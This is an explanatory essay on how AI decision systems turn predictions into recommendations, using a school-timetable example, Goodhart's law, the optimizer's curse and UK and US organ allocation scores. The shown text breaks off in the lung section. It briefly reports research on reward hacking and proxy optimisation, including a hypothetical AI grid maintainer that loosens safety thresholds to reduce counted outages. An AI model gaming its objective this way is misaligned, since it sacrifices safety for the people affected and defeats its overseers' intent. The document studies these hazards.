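# Stakeholder Values and Preference Elicitation in AI Decision Systems: Keeping the Recommended Decision Acceptable

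## How a decision system turns predictions into a recommendation

An AI decision system predicts the result of each decision open to an organisation, scores each result, and recommends the decision with the highest score. People often reject the recommendation. The score may leave out something they care about, or the decision may cross a limit that they hold firmly but nobody wrote down. Preference elicitation means estimating how people value the possible results by asking them questions or observing their choices. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) argues that a system needs to elicit its users' preferences for them to be likely to adopt its recommendations.

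Artificial intelligence is a broader category than decision systems. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A decision system makes predictions in order to recommend something. The OECD definition also allows a system's objectives to be "explicit or implicit". This matters because an organisation that has never written down its objective still has one built into its software.

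### Three timetables

A fictional school district has to choose next year's timetable. Its planners have drawn up three candidates, and a computer model has predicted three things about each.

| Timetable | Yearly bus cost | Children under 11 who start before 7:30 | Teenagers who start at 8:00 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40m | 6,000 | 90% |
| B | $44m | 1,500 | 80% |
| C | $50m | 0 | 40% |

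The costs differ because a bus that has dropped off one school's pupils can make another run for a school that starts later. When many pupils start at the same time, the district needs more buses. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) therefore uses the largest number of pupils starting at once as a stand-in for transport cost, in a simplified version of a real scheduling model for San Francisco. In the fictional district, timetable A spreads out the starting times the most, so young children ride first and teenagers ride later on the same buses. Timetable C brings the starting times closer together, so the district has to pay for extra buses.

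### The parts of the system

An *outcome* is what a decision brings about, and each measured aspect of an outcome is an *attribute*. The outcome of timetable A is a list of three attributes: $40m, 6,000 children, and 90% of teenagers.

The system starts from a set of available decisions. Here there are three, few enough to compare by eye. Planners who chose a starting time for each school separately would face far more. Ten schools with three possible starting times each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, the size of the problem that Drossman and colleagues study.

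A prediction model then links decisions to outcomes. Since the future is uncertain, it usually gives a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single forecast. An *outcome value function*, V for short, turns each outcome into a number so that the system can rank outcomes that differ in several ways. *Add a Little Structure to Your Decision-Making* (Otto and Lee, 2026) describes the simplest version for working statisticians. Somebody gives each objective a *weight*, multiplies the weight by the predicted result for that objective, and adds up the products. A weight sets how much a stated change in one attribute counts against stated changes in the others.

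*Hard limits* come next. A hard limit is a condition that a decision must meet whatever it would gain by breaking it. Decisions that meet every limit are "feasible", or simply allowed. The last part is the solver, the program that searches the allowed decisions and returns the best one. In the standard formulation, which Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, set out with a known value function, the answer is whichever feasible option has the highest value. Where outcomes are uncertain, the solver compares expected values. For a decision d with possible outcomes o,

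expected V of d = Σ P(o | d) × V(o),

that is, the value of each outcome times its probability given the decision, added up over all the outcomes.

The system has to value each possible outcome before it averages, because the reverse order can give a different result. Suppose timetable A is equally likely to cost $36m or $44m, depending on fuel prices, and V is minus the cost in millions. The expected value is −40, the same as if the cost were certain to be $40m. Now suppose V drops by a further 10 points whenever the cost exceeds a budget of $42m. The two outcomes are then worth −36 and −54, so the expected value falls to −45, although the average cost is still $40m. A system that averaged the costs first would still get −40. For the timetables, though, we can treat the figures in the table as certain.

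### What the cheapest timetable leaves out

If the district minimises only cost, V is −40 for A, −44 for B and −50 for C, so the solver returns A. The solver would still return A if that option put 12,000 young children in class before 7:30 instead of 6,000, because V doesn't include early starts.

The parents of a seven-year-old would read the same row differently. Under A, their child would have to get up around six and wait for the bus in the dark for much of the winter. School would end early in the afternoon, while both parents were still at work. Choosing A over B saves the district $4m a year but makes 4,500 more young children start before 7:30. The parents could accept every prediction and agree that A is the cheapest timetable, but they would still refuse it because the formula that selected it has no term for what they object to.

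Suppose the district now counts each young child who starts before 7:30 as equivalent to $1,000 of extra cost. Timetable A comes to $46m, B to $45.5m and C to $50m, so the solver returns B. If the district instead prohibits start times before 7:30 for children under 11, only C is allowed, however much the others would save. The predictions are the same throughout. Parents of teenagers might notice that 60% of their children would start before 8:00 under C, and that none of these formulas includes a term for that either.

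### Which parts are facts and which are value judgements

The bus cost is a factual prediction, so if the district adopts B and the bill comes to $47m, the prediction was wrong. The $1,000 per child can't be checked against a bill or head count, because it expresses how much the district thinks an early start matters. Practitioners of structured decision making, a family of methods for breaking decisions into steps, make it a rule to separate questions of fact from questions of value. The *Structured Decision Making (SDM) Cheat Sheet* describes the procedure as "separating science from values", doing the relevant analysis, and then recombining the parts to decide. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) gives an example from lending, in which a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and somebody must separately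 choose a lending rule, such as "lend to everyone above 80%".

In practice the line is less clear, because the attributes themselves reflect choices. Someone chose 7:30 as the cutoff hour and 11 as the cutoff age, so the table doesn't count a nine-year-old whose start moves from 8:30 to 7:35. Analysts make some of these choices by habit. According to *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024), analysts asked for the "best" vehicle routes often look for the shortest distance or the least time, because those are the classical objectives of their field. A district that asked such an analyst for the best timetable might well get A without anyone having argued for it.

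The same doubt applies to the list of decisions. Otto and Lee imagine a couple who compare cars at length before one partner asks whether they need a car at all. Perhaps the district could pay for supervised walking groups and run fewer buses, but a solver can't select that option unless someone puts it on the list.

Circumstances impose some hard limits, and people choose others. The only hard limit in the model that Drossman and colleagues use is that each school gets exactly one starting time, which is hardly a matter of opinion. They put everything people want in the value function. A rule such as "No child under 11 before 7:30" is a moral or perhaps political commitment, but it has the same mathematical form as that limit and the solver treats it identically, so a reader cannot tell from the form alone which kind of limit it is.

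Predictions also involve value judgements. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues this for predictions about individual people. If a model predicts someone's height, we can check the error with a tape measure. If it predicts a 30% chance that someone will find work, we can observe only whether they find it, never the 30% itself. Engineers make many value-laden choices in producing such a figure, which organisations then present as objective. A small average error is also more useful to the organisation than to any particular person. The district's forecast could be close for the town as a whole but badly off for a few outlying routes, and the families on those routes would have little reason to care about the average. The prediction is still not a matter of taste, but the district cannot leave the "factual" half to its engineers and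 ask about values only afterwards.

Organisations often leave V unstated, partly because people find their values hard to put into words. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) suggests that decision makers should try to spell it out at least roughly, through interviews about their values and a draft objective that is refined with them until it is close enough.

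### Who counts as a stakeholder

The OECD counts as stakeholders all organisations and individuals involved in, or affected by, an AI system, "directly or indirectly". For a school timetable, they include pupils, parents, teachers, taxpayers, bus drivers, and employers whose staff must change their shifts. The timetable also depends on the drivers' cooperation, because the buses do not run if they refuse the new shifts. A stakeholder is therefore anyone who is affected by the decision or whose cooperation is needed to carry it out.

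The person who sets V is often only one of the stakeholders. A formula that minimises cost may represent the transport office's values well but not those of other stakeholders. *A Justice-Based Framework* argues that, in lending and similar decisions, a rule that is best for the decision maker will usually not be fair to the people it is applied to, and that judging its fairness requires a separate estimate of what the decisions are worth to them.

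Once designers have listed the stakeholders, they must still decide whose values enter the formula. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing. He argues that designers have to answer it at the start and can't leave it to the system, because any procedure for deciding who counts already gives some people a say and others none. Children are a hard case. Elections routinely exclude them, and Baum thinks this may not matter greatly as long as their parents have standing, since parents invest so heavily in their children's success. That seems plausible for a seven-year-old, but less convincing for a sixteen-year-old whose parents like an early school start because it suits their own working day. Families who will move into the district in three years have nobody to speak for them.

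### Optimal, accepted and right

A recommendation is *optimal* if no allowed decision has a higher expected V. This mathematical property depends on the list of decisions, the predictions, the value function and the limits. Timetable A is optimal for the cost-only formula, B for the formula that adds $1,000 per child, and C under the hard limit, all of which readers can check from the table. Some practitioners use the word more broadly. *Perspectives on MS Applications*, an article on applied management science, reserves "true optimization" for an analysis that considers every factor with a significant bearing on the situation. This is sound advice for analysts, but it can mislead as a definition, because a district that has only compared three costs could announce "the optimal timetable" and appear to have addressed the parents' concerns.

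Whether people accept a recommendation depends on the people themselves. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) models acceptance separately from value. Each person has a utility for every option and accepts the options whose utility reaches that person's threshold. Two parents may both rank B above A, yet one may accept both options and the other neither. A survey of rankings alone could not distinguish these parents.

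For a group, acceptance also depends on how objections are counted. A head count does not distinguish scattered, mild objections from those of a cohesive minority that ranks an option last. Dong and colleagues propose a rule that does. A group may block an option if all its members withhold consent from it and all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. That share must exceed one minus the group's share of the voters. Suppose parents of young children make up 40% of the people the district consults, and all of them rank timetable A last and refuse it. They prefer B and C, which are two-thirds of the options. Two-thirds exceeds 60%, so they can block A even if everyone else consents. If they made up 30% of the voters, they would need to prefer more than 70% of the options to A, and could not block it. A district that went by the majority alone could adopt A even though 40% of those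 it consulted refused it. The rule is a proposal about when a society ought to give its consent, and other rules are possible.

Putting people's values into V helps with acceptance but does not guarantee it. *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* similarly says that attention to the values at stake in new technologies plausibly makes acceptance more likely but does not ensure it. People may still distrust the predictions or resent how the district reached its decision. In Boston, according to Drossman and colleagues, an attempt to change school hours failed because stakeholders felt excluded.

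Whether a decision is *right* is a moral question that neither the solver nor a survey settles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes an influential view that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility and that AI systems should meet the same standard. That view would tie "right" closely to "optimal", but even someone who holds it needs a defensible V to maximise, and the cost-only formula is not obviously defensible.

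A decision can be accepted without being right, though the temptation to treat the two as the same is probably stronger. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016), a paper on risky technologies, distinguishes a community's acceptance or mere tolerance of something from a judgement that takes the moral issues into account. It lists several ways the two can differ, and most of them apply to the timetable. Parents might accept A because the district told them that no bus would come before 6:45, when some would come at 6:10. The district might have consulted families in the town while the earliest buses served the farms. It might have offered money to a neighbourhood too poor to turn it down. Any of these could produce real acceptance of a timetable that is wrong. Conversely, B could be worth its extra $4m even if taxpayers refuse to pay for it.

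Taebi argues that ethicists still need the stakeholders. People have a moral right to know about the risks others impose on them and to consent to those risks, although he grants that giving every individual a veto would be unworkable. A democracy should also take account of its citizens' differing moral values. His last reason is more practical and directly affects what goes into V. The people affected have local knowledge that outsiders lack. A mother who waits at a bus stop every morning knows that it has no pavement or street light, but the district's table has no column for pavements or street lights.

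## Why an optimum can leave out what people care about

A district can adopt a bus timetable that is optimal for the solver's formula but whose earliest stops have no street lights. The solver has worked correctly, so the repair depends on where else the fault lies. Adding a column for street lights to the data would satisfy a mother who objects to the dark stop, but not a driver who knows that the bus cannot turn round at the end of the lane, or a father who objects that nobody asked him.

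### Kinds of omission

| Fault | In the school district | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | The cost-only formula has no term for early starts. | If this aspect got much worse and nothing else changed, would the score stay the same? |
| Poor measurement, or too short a period | A nine-year-old who starts at 7:35 does not count as an early starter. Next year's bus bill omits a price rise due the year after. | Could the number improve while the thing it stands for gets worse? |
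| Hard limit treated as tradeable | At $1,000 per child, the solver will start a child before 7:30 for any larger saving. | Would a big enough saving make the solver cross the line, when no saving would win over the people who hold it? |
| Losses concentrated on a few | Most of the 1,500 early starters live on the same farm routes. | If the losses moved to other people, would the score stay the same while opinions of the decision changed? |
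| Practical obstacle that only the workers know | The bus cannot turn round at the end of a lane. | Could the people who do the work carry out the decision tomorrow, exactly as written? |
| Objection to the process | The district consulted families in the town but not on the farms. | Would the same person accept the same decision if the organisation had reached it differently? |

One complaint can meet several of these tests. Farm families might object to the early buses, to carrying most of the burden and to hearing about it last. The scores used to allocate livers and lungs have also left out things that both patients and hospitals needed.

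Concentrated losses are a special case of a missing attribute, since the district could add a column for the worst-affected route. They deserve their own row because they are easy to overlook when the table of timetables already has a column for early starts, which seems to cover them.

An objection to the process is harder to resolve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. The district's V is consequentialist, so no choice of weights will make it reflect the fact that the farms were left out of the consultation.

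Researchers who train AI systems by reward use a narrower list. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues with three types of error in the formula: misweighting, ontological errors (measuring the wrong thing for the right concept) and scope errors (measuring over too small an area or too short a time). Misweighting includes the attribute but gives it the wrong weight, which can do as much damage as leaving it out.

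### What happens to an attribute outside the formula

A *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of everything people care about. Suppose the district divides one unit of money between punctual buses, x, and safe bus stops, y, so that x + y = 1. The true value is √x + √y, so each extra bit of spending on either one helps less than the last. The district records only punctuality, so its proxy is √x.

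| Spending on punctuality, x | Proxy, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a district starts at x = 0.3 and raises its proxy, the true value rises until x = 0.5, returns to its starting level at x = 0.7, and then drops quickly. The last hundredth of the budget, from x = 0.99 to 1, adds 0.005 to the proxy but lowers the value of safe stops by 0.1, about twenty times as much. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this general pattern, in which optimisation gives up large amounts of an omitted feature for tiny gains in the proxy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

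Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Every attribute uses some of a limited pool of resources, so once the resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives an AI system a proxy that contains only some of the attributes, and the system increases the proxy step by step until it can go no higher.

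The first theorem says that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged. In the small case, y goes to zero. According to the paper, this need not be bad in itself, because people may care little about the attribute.

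The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility to or below any chosen level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Under some further technical conditions, diminishing returns or rising costs for each attribute are enough to meet this condition.

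The small case fits the first theorem but not the part of the second in which the true value keeps falling. Spending on bus stops cannot go below zero, so the true value stops falling at 1. Many attributes in ordinary decisions have a floor like this. For a school district or a hospital, the first theorem is probably the more useful warning: the solver will use up whatever the formula leaves out if doing so improves the formula's result.

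Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers equally value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The best state gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, the system raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, true utility rises for a while and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers pick.

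### The remedies in the model

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But in the small case, y would stay at 0.7, and x could not change either because the budget is already spent. The rule prevents harm, but it also prevents improvement unless there are unused resources. The system must also hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

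The other remedy is interaction, in which a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. Interaction alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system wrecks an omitted attribute for a negligible gain between two checks, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The paper therefore also assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it uses to increase the proxy.

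With that assumption, the person should include in the proxy whichever attributes currently matter most per unit of resources. At x = 0.3, a little more money for punctuality adds value at a rate of 0.91 per unit, compared with 0.60 for bus stops, so √x is a good proxy for now. At x = 0.5 the two rates are equal and the person should stop. The guarantee covers only small steps, so the system must not change the world faster than people can respond.

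Combining the two remedies works better still. In each round, the system trades only the attribute that matters most against the one that matters least and holds the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best possible state, given diminishing returns and a well-behaved resource limit. But somebody has to know which two attributes those are in every round, and a district can't know that if it has never heard about the unlit bus stop.

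### Including every attribute is not enough

The model covers only proxies that leave out an attribute, but a formula might include every attribute and still be simpler than what people actually value. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that harmful proxies pose a problem for applying decision theory. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth finds the earlier result insightful but thinks it considers too few kinds of proxy.

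Cross and colleagues work out what happens when such a formula gets the trade-offs wrong. The Pareto frontier is the set of options from which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. For any point on the frontier, some formula that rewards every attribute will select it, so the worst possible result is as bad as the worst point on the frontier. They imagine an AI restaurant manager that weighs both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it serves as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

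All three of the district's timetables are on the frontier, since none can be improved in one column without getting worse in another. A formula that includes every column could therefore still select any of them, depending on its weights, so the weights have to be right as well as the list of attributes. In the small case, doubling the weight on punctuality (2√x + √y) gives x = 0.8 and a true value of 1.34, which is worse than the 1.38 the district started with.

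The proof shows that bad formulas exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how often people would write one. They also note that a formula that includes every attribute at least avoids pure waste, because it always leads to the frontier.

Another of their examples shows that a formula can be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst decision. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The system's formula has the first three values right but gives the crash a value of 1. An inspector who checked one setting at random would usually find no error, but the solver chooses the crash because it has the highest value in the formula.

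### The optimizer's curse

A formula can mislead even when its errors are smaller than that. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst whose estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average out to zero. The analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate. On average, that option will still turn out worse than estimated, because options with favourable errors are more likely to rank first.

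Suppose ten timetables would each cost $45m, and the forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1m. The lowest forecast will average about $43.5m, but that timetable will still cost $45m. With ten equally good options, the one that looks best appears about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is, and with three options 0.85, according to calculations by Smith and Winkler reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). With 59,049 timetables, the figure would be a little over 4 if the errors were independent.

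The proof takes two comparisons. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. The winner's true value is at most as high as the true value of that best option. So

estimate(winner) − true value(winner) ≥ estimate(best) − true value(best),

and the right-hand side averages zero.

The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the analyst is then more likely to pick the best one. With three options one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave the average disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The corrected figures shrink much more slowly than the original ones as the options move apart.

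Shared errors also help. If one wrong fuel price makes every timetable look $2m too cheap, their ranking does not change. Timetables built from the same routes share many such errors, so 4 standard deviations is an overestimate for the district.

It is less clear whether the curse leads to worse decisions. Gelman (2026) stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the optimiser is not making bad decisions but overestimating what they will achieve. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay on choosing between charitable programmes, titotal adds that the procedure also favours the more uncertain options. Both can be right. Correcting equally reliable forecasts pulls every option towards the average and usually leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change if some forecasts are much less reliable than others.

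Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by combining it with what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose such timetables cost $45m on average, with a standard deviation of $1m. One has a forecast of $43m with a typical error of $1m, and another has a forecast of $42m with a typical error of $3m. The corrected estimates are $44m and $44.7m, so the district should prefer the timetable that looked more expensive. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that the analyst needs a source for the prior probabilities.

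The effect can be large in practice. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 articles published over a decade in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions. All but two relied on a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions. Bastani and colleagues then simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still estimated employment gains of about 60%. Choosing with one half of the data and evaluating with the other did not reliably solve the problem, because the models fitted to the two halves can be biased in the same direction.

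Published estimates of the gains in real refugee assignment range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that a figure of 60% is weak evidence by itself, but it does not show that the gains are imaginary. One of the research teams has since established gains with a method that does not depend on such a model. People who accept a decision because of a promised gain may reasonably stop accepting it if the gain does not appear.

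Adding attributes does not remove the optimizer's curse, which is a separate problem from omission. A new attribute such as sleep or safety brings its own errors, as does a weight estimated from a survey, and the solver will tend to pick timetables whose benefits the survey happened to overstate.

### When an omitted attribute survives

The proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum assumes that some available decision improves the score by making the omitted attribute worse. Without such a decision, the attribute is safe. For example, the district's table omits diesel fumes, but a solver that cuts costs by cutting mileage also reduces fumes. If the planners add an option to lease older, cheaper buses that emit more fumes, cost is no longer a reliable proxy for fumes, even if it had been for years.

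The district would not have found this problem in its past data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. Designers therefore need to test the proxy on the choices it will guide. The paper also rejects the claims that every proxy becomes harmful and that more optimisation always makes things worse.

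Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a statistical account of when a proxy remains a good guide to the true goal. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and examine options with very high proxy scores. If both parts are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising with the proxy. With a variance of 4 for the goal and 1 for an independent discrepancy, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal still falls to zero among the top scorers, so a weak correlation in that group does not prove that the proxy is harmful.

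Rare but enormous discrepancies between the proxy and the goal are more dangerous, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good option. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's constructed example, large errors also coincide with low values of the goal, and the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. A timetable that scores far better than all the others therefore deserves more suspicion than one that wins narrowly.

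An attribute missing from the score may also get some attention because the people who carry out the decision care about it. A driver paid only for punctuality may still wait for a child who is running down the lane. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmström and Milgrom's economic model of employees with several tasks to AI systems that respond partly to their score and partly to the true goal. In the small case, if the score and the true goal have equal influence, the model gives x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, so safe stops get less than the ideal half but more than nothing. Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable, but their main proof assumes that effort on one aspect of quality never improves another, which is false for mileage and fumes.

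Stopping early also protects omitted attributes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective does worse than one that acts without any information, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of detail about what they value. In their example, an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The proof relies on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals little or nothing about the value of most others. This assumption fits a system with an enormous range of possible actions better than it fits a choice among three timetables that planners can read in an afternoon.

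The same paper proves that a limited amount of optimisation can beat none, even with a poor objective, and calls this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a suitable amount exists but not how to find it, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The same difficulty arises in the small case, where the district's only figure, √x, rises smoothly through x = 0.5, so the district can't tell from it that anything has changed there, although the people waiting at the bus stops could have told them.

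## Organ allocation scores that missed what patients and hospitals needed

In 2015 a patient group told the designers of the United Kingdom's planned liver allocation score that the score would undervalue transplants for young adults. It went into use three years later with the same fault. The United States introduced a comparable score for lungs in 2023, and within four months its managers found that patients with blood type O, the largest group, were getting fewer transplants than before.

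### The liver score stops counting after five years

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that matches donated organs to patients in the UK, began its national scheme for livers in March 2018. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: more years of life from the available livers, and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Earlier regional schemes ranked patients by how ill they were, using UKELD, a short formula based on blood tests.

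Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the new scheme in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* When a liver becomes available, a statistical model uses 28 variables about the donor and the patient to predict how long each patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that offer is refused, the liver is offered to the next patient.

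Both predictions cover only the next five years, so a transplant that would let someone live for another thirty years counts as at most five years, or about 1,826 days, in the model.

To see how this affects patients of different ages, researchers calculated scores using representative synthetic data and the ages and blood results of people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. The two age groups were equally ill, with a median UKELD of 56 in both.

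| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| First row minus second row | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences is not exactly the difference between two medians. The older group scores almost twice as high because the groups are 598 days apart without a transplant but only 26 days apart with one. Most patients in either group survive for most of the five years after a transplant, so the model can hardly show that a younger patient gains more.

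Suppose, for illustration, that a typical older patient would live for 12 years after a transplant and a typical younger one for 30. The older patient would gain a little over 11 years. The younger patient might live longer without a transplant than a five-year model can show, but even if they lived six years without one, they would gain 24 years from it. Counting survival beyond five years would therefore reverse the model's ranking and put the younger patient first.

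The score measures survival over too short a period, one of the types of omission identified for the bus timetable. Moving a liver from the younger patient to the older one raises the total score but lowers the years of life gained. The designers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the choice also undid one of the main reasons for building the score. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival after a transplant is close to 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant.

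### The warning of 2015

The patient group had made this point in the official consultation, objecting that a five-year cap would underestimate the years that younger patients stood to gain. It added that a long wait damages a young adult's chances of a career and a family, and that "younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives".

Better data and a longer horizon would address the first objection. The second would remain even if everyone's lifespan could be predicted perfectly, because it is based partly on how much life a person has already had. The score doesn't include that attribute.

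Asking stakeholders therefore revealed the problem early enough to act on it. NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working unit on liver offering in November 2013 and has discussed the principles of its policy at annual meetings with patient groups. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the developers did not act on the warning, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect was. Comparing the scores for two equally ill patients, one aged 30 and one aged 65, would have shown them.

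Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned of the score's existence by accident, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2023. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She found out how it affected people her age from a web calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team. No doctor could override the score, and she had no way to appeal. Lengthening the score's time horizon would not address these objections to the process.

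### The cancer error

The score also had a modelling fault unrelated to anyone's values. It uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different sets of records. Together, the models predicted that a patient on the waiting list would live longer with cancer than without it, all else being equal. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a lower score, so patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years.

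Finding this false prediction required entering the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without. A liver specialist with access to a score calculator would probably have noticed it within an afternoon. A survey of patients' priorities would not have found it, and neither would checking each model's coefficients separately, since each set could look reasonable alone.

A reader's comment on the essay cites a published reply by Raj and colleagues, who say that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and to do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower score for some of these patients, but it hardly justifies a model in which cancer prolongs life.

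NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates on 4 October 2022, which corrected the bias against cancer patients. On 23 May 2023 it also removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the non-cancer models, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Neither revision lengthened the five-year period.

### The case for the liver score

Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found that the scheme saved more lives than the one it replaced. They suspect that national sharing, or a better assessment of need, contributed more to this improvement than the prediction of benefit did.

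The longer record is mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults who joined the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Among those who joined in the scheme's first six and a half years, the figure varied between 6% and 12%, depending on the period. The comparison is harder to interpret because the pandemic disrupted transplantation in some of those years.

The score also has a moral defence, which is that a patient with nine months to live has a more urgent claim than one with more than two years, whatever their ages. The death rate on the waiting list did become more equal across age groups after 2018. Someone who thinks the sickest should come first could therefore think the score is right, even though it doesn't do what its publicity describes. However, the Scottish results count against this defence, because some older patients could score high enough to expect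 an offer while their UKELD was still below 49, the minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because the score ranked them first in the country, and another 285 had received livers by other routes. The score covers only some donated livers. Those from donors whose hearts have stopped, for example, still go to a transplant centre rather than a named patient.

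These figures disprove the claim that a young adult can never come first, but they don't show whether young adults come first as often as they should, because that depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were.

The score remains in use. In late 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant told its liver advisers that statisticians were helping to evaluate changes arising from a formal review of the scheme, so that "no patients are disadvantaged". In mid-2026 it still named the Transplant Benefit Score as the basis for matching in its public description of the scheme. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting longer follow-up data, or requiring the age distribution of recipients to stay roughly in line with what society considers fair, which somebody would have to define.

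### How the United States scores lung patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs organ matching in the United States, under the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Until 2023 it sorted lung patients into ordered groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and ranked them by a medical score within each group. A patient just beyond that distance came after everyone in that group. On 9 March 2023 the network replaced the groups with one Composite Allocation Score out of 100, an approach it calls continuous distribution.

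To choose the weights, the network had asked members of the transplant community to compare the attributes in pairs, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Its Lung Transplantation Committee then examined simulations of versions that gave 10, 15 or 20 points to placement efficiency, a measure of how easily the organ can reach the patient's hospital. Some versions gave medical urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant. The committee chose 10 points for efficiency and equal weights for urgency and survival, as shown in the middle column. The last column shows the weights after a disputed change in May 2026.

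| Attribute | Points from March 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find: blood type, antibodies, height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access: under 18, or a past living donor | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

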